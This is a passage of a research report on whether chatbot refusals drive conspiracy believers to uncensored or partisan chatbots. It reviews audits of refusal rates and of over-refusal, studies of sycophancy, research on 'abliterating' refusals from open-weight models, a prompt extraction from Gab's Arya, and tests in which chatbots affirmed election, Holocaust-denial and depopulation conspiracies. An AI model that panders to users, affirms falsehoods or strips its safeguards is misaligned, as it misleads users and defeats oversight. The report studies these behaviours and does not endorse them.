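The most recent detailed refusal rates come from the political scientist Joan Timoneda, who ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems in July 2026. Each scripted user revealed a political view over several messages of small talk, then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer. Timoneda assigned the views at random and kept everything else the same, so differences in how a system treated liberals and conservatives must come from the views they expressed. Two language models labelled the replies, and their labels matched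 94% of the time.

Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if the system takes no position, even if it lays out the arguments at length. Under this report's definitions, many of those replies would count as presenting both sides, and his refusal rates would be much lower. His low rates are therefore more informative than his high ones.

| System | Abortion | Climate change | Nazism |
|---|---|---|---|
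| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | 16% | 0% |

The abortion column mostly shows that companies disagree about whether a chatbot should have opinions on contested moral questions. The moon landing is a question of fact with overwhelming evidence on one side, so it is closer to climate change, where five of the six systems never refused. Timoneda also tested vaccine safety to check whether his results on scientific questions were specific to climate change, and he found similar results.

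Gemma's 16% refusal rate on climate change came mostly from replies to users who already doubted the evidence, which matters for the displacement claim. It took a position in nearly all of its replies to users who accepted the science or were undecided, but in only 52% and 58% of its replies to the two groups of sceptics. An audit without scripted political identities would have missed this, because Gemma answered in line with the scientific consensus when users revealed nothing about themselves.

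Claude also treated users unequally on abortion, taking a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and 3% of its replies to everyone else. Its answers to conservatives leaned both ways, so it was not simply agreeing with them.

Assistants sometimes answered after an initial refusal if the user insisted. In an earlier set of conversations from February 2026, Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its replies to the first question and first follow-up. After the second follow-up, it took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. Grok 4.3 was more likely to take a position from the start and no longer accommodated liberals. This also shows how quickly a new release can change the results.

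These figures don't cover Gemini, the Google chatbot that refused so often in 2024. Timoneda instead tested Gemma, an open-weight model. He also queried the other companies' models directly rather than through the apps most people use, where extra instructions or filters could add refusals. The New Republic describes a Washington Post test from June 2026 in which Gemini gave both-sides answers to political questions far more often than its rivals. Google may have replaced many of its refusals with such answers. Refusal rates may also depend on language. Timoneda cites research by Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

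If refusals are now this rare on factual questions, displacement must be rare too. In the earlier illustration, assistants refused 200 of 1,000 believers, and five reached an affirming chatbot as a result. With the other rates unchanged, a refusal rate of 1% would reduce that to one believer in 4,000. This estimate assumes that assistants treat conspiracy theories the same way they treat climate change, and no audit described here has tested that on current models with users who clearly believe a theory.

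### Affirmation without leaving

Mainstream assistants can also affirm a user's beliefs. Developers train them partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the models learn to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. All six systems Timoneda tested were sycophantic about pineapple on pizza, praising it to users who liked it and being less positive about it with users who didn't.

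*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok for the same behaviour on political questions. Language models played users with different politics who never stated their ideology, and held long conversations with the chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The study found that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared early and was strongest for users with extreme views, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged them to act on those views in the real world.

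A chatbot can move towards a user's view without affirming it. For example, it might start by rejecting a claim about vaccines and end by calling the user's doubts understandable, but never tell him anything false. The 60–90% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often these chatbots affirm conspiracy theories.

Timoneda's results on climate change look more reassuring. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics almost the same answer as everyone else, even under pressure. The two studies may have measured different things. Timoneda asked for a verdict, while Bisbee and colleagues also measured agreement, validation and confidence over a whole conversation. A chatbot can keep to its verdict and still flatter the user during the conversation. Timoneda saw something similar on abortion, where DeepSeek and Mistral usually declined to give an opinion when asked directly but had already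 sided with the user during the small talk.

Grok went further, taking the sceptics' side outright in a fifth to a third of its replies to them and calling global warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. When a user revealed no view, it stayed close to the scientific consensus.

The harm from displacement therefore depends on how the first assistant would have answered. In the previous section's simple model, a user who stays and gets an answer hears a correction. If his usual chatbot would have drifted towards his view over a long conversation, he loses less by leaving, and he could become more convinced even if he stayed.

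## Counts and tests of open-weight models with refusals removed

A user who gives up on mainstream assistants could download an open-weight model and run it at home. Some people alter these models to refuse less, by training them further or by suppressing the internal activity that accompanies a refusal. They often share the results on Hugging Face, the main website for distributing open-weight models, where researchers can count and test them. But researchers can't see who uses the altered models or why, which they would need to know to tell whether refusals send conspiracy believers there.

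### The makers and their reasons

Hobbyists began releasing models labelled "uncensored" in 2023. In *Uncensored Models*, the software engineer Eric Hartford gave four reasons for making them. He argued that no single company should choose one set of values for everybody: "Democrats deserve their model. Republicans deserve their model." He also thought refusals got in the way of legitimate uses, such as novels with evil characters, erotic role-play and curiosity about dangerous subjects. He believed that a computer should do what its owner wants, and that people who want to build their own values into a model need to start from one that doesn't already have OpenAI's values.

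Hartford thought it was good for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he never mentioned conspiracy theories. Still, his argument that every faction deserves a model is an argument for partisan chatbots. He also wrote that when he asks his own model a question, "I do not want it arguing with me", which is a complaint about corrections as much as refusals. He tried to remove answers he considered biased as well as refusals, so from early on "uncensored" could mean more than willing to answer.

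The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford a grant, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that refusals in 13 open-weight models depended on one internal pattern, and that suppressing it made the models comply. Hobbyists call models altered in this way "abliterated". Software now automates the process, so it no longer takes an expert, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story carried by WYSU. Companies have also begun selling access to such models, including one described in SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

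Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the automated tools, told NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that powerful people will keep unrestricted models for themselves. A conspiracy believer who distrusts large institutions might well agree, but Weidmann was talking about control over information in general, not about people whose conspiracy questions went unanswered.

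### How many there are

The most detailed count is in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), by Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University. He searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "jailbreak", and dropped those that don't generate text. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories, which are folders that usually hold one model each. That was less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time.

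His search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models that nobody had altered to remove refusals. It also includes repackaged copies. More than half of the repositories contain files in a format designed for home computers, and the largest account, with 1,593 repositories, seems to specialise in converting and hosting models. The search would have missed altered models that their makers described in other words.

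Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a different method and found more models. They mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face descended from one another and from known training data, then used these links to infer which ones lacked safeguards. They checked 84 of the models they identified, and all were uncensored by their definition. That definition covers any model without safeguards, including those never trained to refuse, such as the most popular model in their count, which has over 19 million downloads.

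| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | Repositories that matched the search terms by September 2025 |
| WYSU (NPR) | Over 6,000 | "Abliterated" models only, in May 2026 |

The counts overlap and use different definitions, so the falling numbers in the table don't mean uncensored models are becoming rarer. NPR reports about 600 abliterated models in 2024, which makes the increase roughly tenfold. In Sokhansanj's data, monthly releases grew most in the second half of 2024, with jumps after large developers published new open-weight models. Growth was slowing by August 2025, which he links to a shortage of notable new models to alter.

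Mainstream assistants declined fewer and fewer of NewsGuard's prompts over part of this period. If refusals about news and politics were the main reason for altering models, interest in altering them should have fallen too. New models and easier tools fit the timing better. This is only weak evidence against displacement, because the counts measure what makers released rather than what users wanted, and assistants still refuse requests on other subjects such as explosives.

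Sokhansanj found 1,303 accounts hosting these models. The top five had 60.6% of downloads, and the top 20 had 85.8%. Most seem to belong to individuals or small teams, so a handful of hobbyists have a lot of influence over what uncensored models are like.

### The test of 20 altered models

To check whether the models behave as labeled, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unmodified ones. He asked for things like drug recipes, phishing scripts, discriminatory hiring rules and material that would break EU or Chinese regulations. GPT-5 classified the replies. Sokhansanj also classified 300 of them himself, and for 99.7% of those, his classification of whether the model had complied matched GPT-5's.

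The altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. One unmodified model raised the second average by complying with 39%; the other four averaged about 14%. Only a few of the altered models were versions of the five unmodified ones, so this was mostly not a before-and-after comparison, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain it. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a separate test of terrorism-related requests, in which two altered models complied with 89% and 100%.

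Altered models can still refuse. They failed to comply with a fifth of Sokhansanj's requests, and only about three percentage points of that were errors and nonsense. They complied least often when he asked for bigoted material, and he suggests that their makers may not have made such requests a priority.

The paper's abstract gives election disinformation as an example of what the requests were meant to elicit, but none of the published requests is about an election. The nearest is probably one for a fake news article saying that the European Parliament had voted to ban renewable energy. Three others, which are closer to conspiracy theories, are for an argument that the Holocaust never happened, a theory about a global Jewish plot, and a tweet claiming that vaccines are designed to depopulate the Global South. Another, listed under Chinese rules on fake news, is for a post saying that COVID-19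 came from a laboratory leak.

These prompts all request a piece of writing rather than asking whether the claim is true. A model might write the vaccine tweet for a propagandist and still tell a worried parent that vaccines don't cause depopulation. The results therefore show that altered models could help people spread conspiracy theories, but not what the models would tell a believer who asked about one.

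Sokhansanj comes close to the displacement claim when he recommends letting communities or individuals adapt a model to their own values, so that they don't feel compelled to use a fully uncensored one. The idea is reasonable, but he has no user data to show whether anyone feels compelled to do so.

### What a download count can show

The models in Sokhansanj's dataset had 43.1 million downloads, not counting about a tenth of the repositories, for which he had no figures. One ordinary model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, put downloads of Alibaba's whole Qwen family at 325.4 million in September 2025 and those of Meta's Llama family at 323.7 million. Their combined total is about 15 times that of the altered models, although the two studies processed their data differently. Downloads of the leading ordinary open models also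 rose sixfold in the year to March 2026.

Many altered models probably have very few users. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). Even one of Hartford's well-known early models had only 1,441 downloads in a month, according to its model card on the Cognitive Computations account.

Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, including those from bots and automated software tests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses stricter internal records from Hugging Face, which count at most one download per user per model per day. Its analysis still had to correct for outdated software that kept fetching old models without any real use. Even under the stricter rule, a programmer whose software fetches a model every day adds 365 downloads a year,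 while someone who installs it once and talks to it every evening adds one.

Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Sokhansanj thinks this is rare for uncensored models, since he found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many developers. But companies can also run their own copies. Lin and colleagues examined 188 web applications and found 52 that used uncensored models.

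Those 52 applications offered erotic role-play, storytelling, uncensored chat, and help with hacking and malicious code. Lin and colleagues were looking for criminal misuse, so they could easily have missed a group discussing the moon landing. "Uncensored chat" could also cover almost anything. NPR's examples include people who said they had made pornography and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives. The people NPR interviewed also described legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police.

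Privacy is another possible motive. A model on a home computer works without the internet, and no company sees the questions. This might appeal to a believer who distrusts Google, but it would also appeal to someone with an embarrassing medical question. An open-weight model with its refusals intact offers the same privacy.

A download could come from a researcher, a programmer, someone who enjoys role-play, a privacy enthusiast or software. Conspiracy believers refused by mainstream assistants may also be among the downloaders, but the download records don't identify them or show which chatbot they used before. Finding that out would require asking users.

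### What altered models say about conspiracy theories

A model that no longer refuses may still say that astronauts landed on the moon. No known test has measured how often a range of altered models say that conspiracy theories are true.

The closest evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who tested their 13 models before and after removing refusals. Scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but all 13 models did worse on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions on subjects where people often believe falsehoods. Their scores on it fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points, with an average drop of about 3.2.

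This suggests that removing refusals makes models slightly less truthful, but the scores don't show how much of the drop came from questions about conspiracy theories, because the test also covers stereotypes, everyday misconceptions and many other topics. The choice of model mattered more than the alteration. The altered version of Meta's largest Llama 3 model in the test scored 59.5, higher than any of the other 12 models scored before alteration.

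Arditi and colleagues also published two replies from altered models. They asked a small Llama 3 model why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model corrected the premise. The altered one said there was no definitive proof, but listed reasons why governments might not acknowledge "the truth", such as fear of panic. This is closer to presenting both sides than to affirming the claim, though a believer would probably find it encouraging. When they asked an altered version of the larger Llama 3 model for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there was none and explained how we know the Earth is round.

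The UFO reply is the more worrying one because the original model had not refused. The alteration was meant to remove refusals, but here it also weakened a correction. If this happens often, uncensored models could be more sympathetic to conspiracy theories than the way they are made would suggest. But Arditi and colleagues chose these single replies, from models of different sizes, as illustrations, so the replies can't show how common the effect is.

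Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, told NPR that some altered models are bubbly and will praise a user's idea of building a bomb. A model that responds enthusiastically to every idea could make a conspiracy believer more confident without stating that the theory is true. However, praising a plan is different from confirming a belief, and unaltered chatbots also flatter their users.

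Besides removing refusals, some makers train models on deliberately harmful text, as Lin and colleagues describe, which could change what a model asserts as well as what it will discuss. Users can also instruct a model to play someone who thinks NASA faked the Moon landing. The model may then affirm the theory, but an unaltered model might do the same in that role, in which case the missing refusals would not be the cause.

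Researchers could run a proper test fairly easily by asking the original and altered versions of the same models FitzGerald and colleagues' questions, then counting how often each version refuses, corrects the claim, presents both sides or affirms it. Since 20 accounts supply most of the downloads, a modest sample of their most popular models would cover much of what people download.

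## Tests of chatbots sold as uncensored or conservative

A user who leaves a mainstream assistant after a refusal can choose from several chatbots sold as uncensored or conservative. Journalists and researchers have tested these products on conspiracy theories more directly than they have the altered models that people run at home. The answers varied widely by product. Uncensored AI and Gab's Arya often affirmed conspiracy theories, but Truth Social's search tool rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, and Elon Musk's Grok usually resembled a mainstream assistant.

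### The products and how they work

Gab, a far-right social network, launched 91 chatbot characters in 2024, including Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump. Gilbert, in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, reported that Arya, the default chatbot, listed its hidden instructions when WIRED prompted it for them. They included "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and an instruction to oppose vaccines. ReadWrite's *Gab's 91 chatbots spout extremist rhetoric* quotes other lines that called climate change a scam and the 2020 election rigged.

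Gab wrote its chatbot Arya a list of beliefs, which makes Arya partisan, although Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, defended the platform as "unbiased and uncensored". Torba has also written that unrestricted AI "starts talking about taboo truths no one wants to hear", in a post quoted by GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology. If that were true, Gab would probably not have needed to give Arya the list.

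Enoch comes from Brighteon, the media company of Mike Adams, who also runs the conspiracy site Natural News. According to Greece Fact Check, supporters of Adams had already trained a chatbot called Neo-LLM on more than 100,000 Natural News articles. Brighteon launched Enoch around the start of July 2025, and its channel called it a "reality-based" engine that "beats ChatGPT and Grok". One version runs offline on phones and laptops, and Brighteon advertises that nobody can censor or surveil it.

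Trump Media & Technology Group, which owns Truth Social, released a test version of Truth Search AI in August 2025. The answers come from Perplexity, one of the chatbots in FitzGerald and colleagues' audit, but Truth Social can restrict which websites they draw on. Jason Dick and Troy Weber founded Uncensored AI in Omaha, Nebraska, in 2023. Grok is harder to classify because Musk promotes it as an anti-"woke" product but many people use it as an ordinary assistant.

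| Product | Maker | Promise | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | Gab | Christian values and conservative principles | Written instructions, possibly with further training |
| Enoch | Brighteon | Knowledge that nobody can censor | Training on material its maker selected |
| Truth Search AI | Trump Media | AI search inside Truth Social | Perplexity's answers with a narrow choice of sources |
| Uncensored AI | Dick and Weber | Unfiltered information on controversial topics | Unclear |
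| Grok | Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX | "Truth-seeking" answers | xAI's own model, with frequent adjustments |

Testers have concentrated on conservative products, so much less is known about chatbots for the left, though these can be built. For a demonstration rather than a product, New York Times reporters gave chatbots liberal and conservative views by feeding them millions of posts from Reddit and Parler, as described in the newspaper's 2024 article *See how easily AI chatbots can be taught to spew disinformation*.

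The closest thing to a left-leaning product in recent coverage is NewsGuard AI, which the ratings company NewsGuard launched in June 2026 but markets as a fact-checker for everyone. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, accuses it of repeating left-wing talking points about sex and gender and of citing mostly liberal news sites. The complaint is about one-sided answers, not conspiracy theories.

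### Uncensored AI

In June 2026, NewsGuard reported that the chatbot Uncensored AI had falsely claimed that Democrats rigged the 2020 election, that Israeli agents killed the conservative influencer Charlie Kirk, and that Trump staged attempts on his own life. Thomas and Schumann describe the findings for Euronews in *Uncensored AI*.

Only the election claim is popular mainly among conservatives. Belief that Trump staged the Butler shooting is far more common among Democrats, so Uncensored AI might suit some believers whom a chatbot built for conservatives would not.

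NewsGuard also found that influencers were posting the chatbot's answers as evidence. Sulaiman Ahmed asked it who killed Kirk and shared a screenshot of its reply that the murder "reeks of a professional hit". Matt Wallace said that when he asked it to analyse two of the attempts on Trump's life, it suggested "ties to a government program". Mike Engleman posted a reply that accused the Democratic Party of illegal ballot harvesting. Together, the three have 3.4 million followers on X. TVP Info's *AI i dezinformacja*, a Polish report on the same findings, also describes people using the chatbot to promote false political claims.

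These men were using the chatbot to persuade an audience, not to find an answer after a refusal. There is no sign that ChatGPT or Gemini had refused to answer them first. Someone promoting a claim has a reason to use Uncensored AI even if every mainstream assistant answers him, because he has no use for a correction. He can also ask repeatedly and post only the reply that suits him best. The case is therefore weak evidence that refusals drive people to such chatbots. It does suggest another way for people to encounter an affirming answer, since Ahmed's followers could read one without opening a different chatbot.

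Thomas and Schumann also ran their own tests on European topics. Uncensored AI called the Great Replacement, the theory that elites are deliberately replacing Europe's population through immigration, a "documented policy". It called the Holocaust a lie and claimed that Hitler only meant to deport Jews to Madagascar. Asked whether the EU manipulates elections in member states, it answered that the EU "rigged them with surgical precision" and called doubters "sheep".

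The chatbot sometimes gave more balanced replies to the same questions. Thomas and Schumann say it produced conspiracy theories most of the time, but they don't give a count. A believer who gets a balanced reply could presumably ask again and get a more agreeable one.

Uncensored AI's swearing and talk of "sheep" go well beyond simply not refusing, and suggest that someone instructed or trained it to sound like a conspiracy theorist. Its makers did not answer Euronews's request for comment.

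NewsGuard has a commercial interest here, since it announced its own chatbot on 23 June and advertised it as doing the opposite of existing chatbots "in every respect" (NewsGuard, 2026). But Euronews got the replies about the Holocaust, immigration and EU elections in its own tests, so NewsGuard isn't the only source of evidence that Uncensored AI affirms conspiracy theories.

### Arya with Gab's instructions

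The most thorough test of Arya is *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a group that studies extremism. It compared ten chatbots: Arya, Grok, four other mainstream assistants, Meta AI and three companion apps. Two analysts each held conversations of up to ten turns with every chatbot about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They played a curious user, a convinced one, and one considering acting on his beliefs.

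Both analysts opened with the same two prompts, then chose their own follow-ups, pressing harder when a chatbot seemed to validate something harmful. This produced 180 replies per chatbot. Each analyst rated every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk), including those from the other's conversations, and the two discussed any disagreements.

Of Arya's 180 replies, 162 scored 4 or 5, compared with 54 of about 1,620 replies from the other nine chatbots combined. In 76% of its replies, Arya actively encouraged the user's views or took them further, often by adding conspiratorial claims the user hadn't raised.

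Arya did this most often with the curious user, in 97% of replies, compared with 60% for the convinced one. Dukić and colleagues suggest that the convinced user's messages were already so extreme that Arya had little to add. Moving to Arya may therefore do more harm to someone who merely wants to check a theory than to a committed believer.

These ratings don't directly measure how often Arya affirms conspiracy theories. A reply could score highly for encouraging hatred without affirming a specific conspiracy theory, and the study included no questions about the moon landing. But validating conspiracy theories was the most common harm in the higher-risk replies across all ten chatbots.

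The study also adds to the evidence that mainstream assistants rarely refuse. Even on these subjects, the nine chatbots other than Arya refused to continue in only about 2% of replies, and were vague or changed the subject in another 7%.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes rather than conversations. It asked each question on the Political Compass Test and a Pew Research Center quiz three times. Arya was the most conservative of the seven on the Political Compass and fell into Pew's furthest-right category, "faith and flag conservative". It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20.

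Arya was also erratic. Its answers to 42.5% of the questions differed across the three attempts, though its views were nearly always conservative. It also sometimes jumbled its words, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong".

### The Washington Post's test

The Washington Post got a very different result for Arya in June 2026. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models political questions about subjects such as the electoral college and the death penalty, and limited each answer to 30 words. He then sorted the answers by hand, by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The questions came from researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth, whose original study put 30 of them to 24 models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

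Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the shares for each company's model.

| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

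The test had 30 questions, so Arya's 3% is one answer. Schaul writes that Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one, which doesn't quite match these shares. The 12-times figure may include the repeat runs, in which the Post asked each model every question five times.

The most likely reason Arya rated Republicans far above Democrats in one test but leaned left in another is that the Post and Brookings tested slightly different things. The Post reached every model through an API, a connection for programmers, and supplied its own system prompt. If that prompt replaced Gab's, the Post tested the underlying model without the instructions that make it Arya. Brookings used the paid version that Gab sells to customers. Gab may also have changed the model between tests, and it did not answer the Post's questions.

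According to *A.I. Hall of Horrors*, a sympathetic blog post by deepd1ve, Gab later ran the Post's questions on its "right-wing" chatbot Arya and used the results on a promotional page. In one quoted answer, Arya defended the electoral college as a protection against majority tyranny. The results are advertising, but they fit the idea that Gab's own set-up affects Arya's answers.

The Post's prompt also affected the other models' results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude and got similar results. The share of GPT-5.5's answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the 30-word limit, to 34% without any system prompt, and to about 16% when the retest also excluded fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Claude's share fell from 38% to zero over the same steps.

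The prompt told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The retest suggests that the word "essay" may have led them to argue for one side, though the difference was within the margin of error. The retest did not include Arya or Grok, so nobody knows how much their results would have changed.

The Post's test is also weak evidence about conspiracy theories, because its questions were about policy. A chatbot can favour higher taxes on the wealthy and still say that NASA faked the moon landing. So the finding that Arya leaned left wouldn't contradict the finding that it validates conspiracy theories, even if both tests had used the same set-up.

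### Truth Search AI

Truth Social's Truth Search AI and Perplexity's free website gave mostly similar answers to seven questions in Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025), even though they had no sources in common. The questions included what happened on 6 January 2021 and whether Trump lost the 2020 election. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in all seven of Truth Search AI's answers, while Perplexity's website cited a wider range, including Wikipedia, Reddit and NPR. Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social would be responsible for any limit on sources.

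Brookings likewise found that Truth Search AI cited only a handful of conservative outlets, yet scored left of centre on the Political Compass and as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz. The sources often had little to do with the question. For a question about public broadcasting, its citations included an article about the Chinese Communist Party. This suggests that the model's answers depended little on the sources it cited.

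The political outlet The Bulwark then asked Truth Search AI whether Trump had lied about the 2020 election being rigged and stolen. It answered "Yes" and cited the courts, official investigations and Trump's own advisers, in an exchange quoted in Mediaite's *Truth Social's New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs*. The Independent reports that the tool also contradicted Trump about the Capitol riot, grocery prices and his part in ending foreign wars.

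Someone who believed the election was stolen and switched to Truth Social's tool would have got a correction, at least when The Bulwark tried it. Believers might take the correction more seriously there because it would appear on Trump's own site beside links to Fox News, but nobody has tested this. The company could also change the tool. At launch it said it would refine the search function in response to user feedback, and some users may dislike these answers.

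### Grok

FitzGerald and colleagues suggested that a user dissatisfied with Gemini might go to Grok, so Grok's answers matter more to the displacement claim than those of the smaller products. Grok's answers have also changed a lot.

In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". According to Brookings, Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". The New York Times compared Grok's May and July versions and found that its answers to more than half of a set of political questions had moved to the right. Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause of the shift. Overnight changes to single answers look more like the result of edited instructions.

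Days after xAI released a version of Grok meant to be less "politically correct", the chatbot praised Hitler, ranted about Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised. The Antisemitism Research Center, part of an advocacy group, says many people blamed the new version directly.

Torba presented this as a selling point. In an email to Gab's users, quoted by the Blue Square Alliance, he wrote that Arya worked this way "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature". Some weeks later, X banned Gab AI's account after it posted about Nazi Germany in 1933, according to the blog Fandom Pulse, which objected to the ban in *X Bans Gab AI After It Gives Information On Bank Nationalization*. Grok had replied to the post, calling it inaccurate and antisemitic.

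Grok's replies were much less risky in later tests. In the study by Dukić and colleagues, only two of its 180 replies scored 4 or 5 for risk, compared with 14 for Gemini. About three-quarters of Grok's replies refuted the user and added detailed guidance or resources, the highest share of any chatbot. Only Claude's replies had a lower average risk score.

Grok's politics are mixed too. In the Post's test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. It moved to the right on one of Brookings' two quizzes and came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public views, and infers that somebody adjusted it on certain topics. Climate change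 may be another of these topics, since Grok sided with some of Timoneda's sceptics.

The Western Journal's *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance* quotes a commenter who says he switched to Grok after another AI refused his request. He asked the AI in a web browser for the demographics of New York's registered voters in September 2026, and it declined, citing "election integrity concerns". He told it he would "use an AI that actually works", asked Grok, and got the information in seconds. The comment is unverified and appeared in a partisan outlet. It fits the first part of the displacement claim, that refusals lead users to other chatbots. It doesn't show the new chatbot affirming a conspiracy theory, since the commenter wanted statistics and Grok apparently supplied them.

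### Simulated partisans

The Financial Times tried to estimate how chatbots, including Grok, affect their users' politics. Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026) reported that the chatbots drew people away from extreme positions. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, language models played the users and discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Half of these simulated users had a persona based on real people's beliefs, and the other half gave no sign of their politics.

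Grok drew conversations towards the centre-right, which moved most users to the right but conservative hardliners towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew conversations towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy claims about rigged elections or vaccines causing autism.

James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objects that the analysis largely assumed its result about opinions. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the original opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's, so any reply less extreme than the user counts as moderating the user. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), a hardliner at 10 who gets a reply from Grok at 6 ends up at 9.2, whether or not a real person would have moved at all.

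The objection is strong, and it means the analysis measured what chatbots say more than what people come to believe. But the finding about conspiracy claims doesn't depend on the formula, because it only counts how often the chatbots agreed with them. The finding also fits the low risk scores that Dukić and colleagues gave Grok. A chatbot can move towards a user's view, as in *AI Pandering*, and still be less extreme than the user.

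Burn-Murdoch tested the most widely used chatbots, so his results say nothing about Arya, Enoch or Uncensored AI.

### When the label is a good guide

A conservative label is often a poor guide to a chatbot's answers, because most chatbots are trained on much the same text. The Decoder suggests that Grok's developers trained it on the same data as its rivals, or even on its rivals' replies. Adding a few lines of instructions will change a chatbot's answers on the subjects they mention, but not on most others. Changing only its sources, as Truth Social did, may change the answers even less.

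Another article in UnHerd questions whether anyone could build a model that codes well and reasons sensibly about everything, yet trusts the right-wing account Libs of TikTok more than the prestige press. It also argues that a source can influence people only if they think it is giving them straight information. A company that wants people to use its chatbot for work may therefore keep it fairly accurate, whatever its owner's politics, while one that sells mainly to conspiracy believers has less reason to do so.

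The label "uncensored" or "conservative" is a better guide to a chatbot's answers about a theory when the maker's instructions address that theory and are in force. In 2024, Arya's instructions called the 2020 election rigged, and when WIRED asked who won, it answered Donald Trump. It also told WIRED that climate change wasn't real, as its instructions implied.

Training on a maker's own publications probably has a broader effect, because it can cover thousands of claims that nobody would think to list. Brighteon posted an answer from Enoch that called climate change a hoax whose "ultimate goal" was global depopulation. Brighteon chose this answer to promote the product, so it doesn't show how often Enoch replies this way. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025) also reports that Enoch and Arya played down violence by right-wing groups.

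None of the instructions that WIRED and ReadWrite quoted mention the moon landing, and none of these tests asked about it. Arya might agree with someone who thinks NASA faked it, because its instructions encourage suspicion of official accounts in general, or it might give the underlying model's ordinary answer. Its response to someone who believes the 2020 election was rigged is easier to predict.

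The number of believers who get an affirming reply after a refusal also depends on which chatbot they choose. In the earlier illustration, refusals sent ten of 1,000 believers to uncensored or partisan chatbots, and five of them reached one that affirmed the theory. Suppose instead that nine of the ten chose Grok and one chose Arya, and take the share of high-risk replies in Dukić and colleagues' study as a rough stand-in for affirmation. That share was about 1% for Grok and 90% for Arya, so about one of the ten would get an affirming reply. If all ten chose Arya, about nine would.

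## Surveys and usage records of who uses which chatbot

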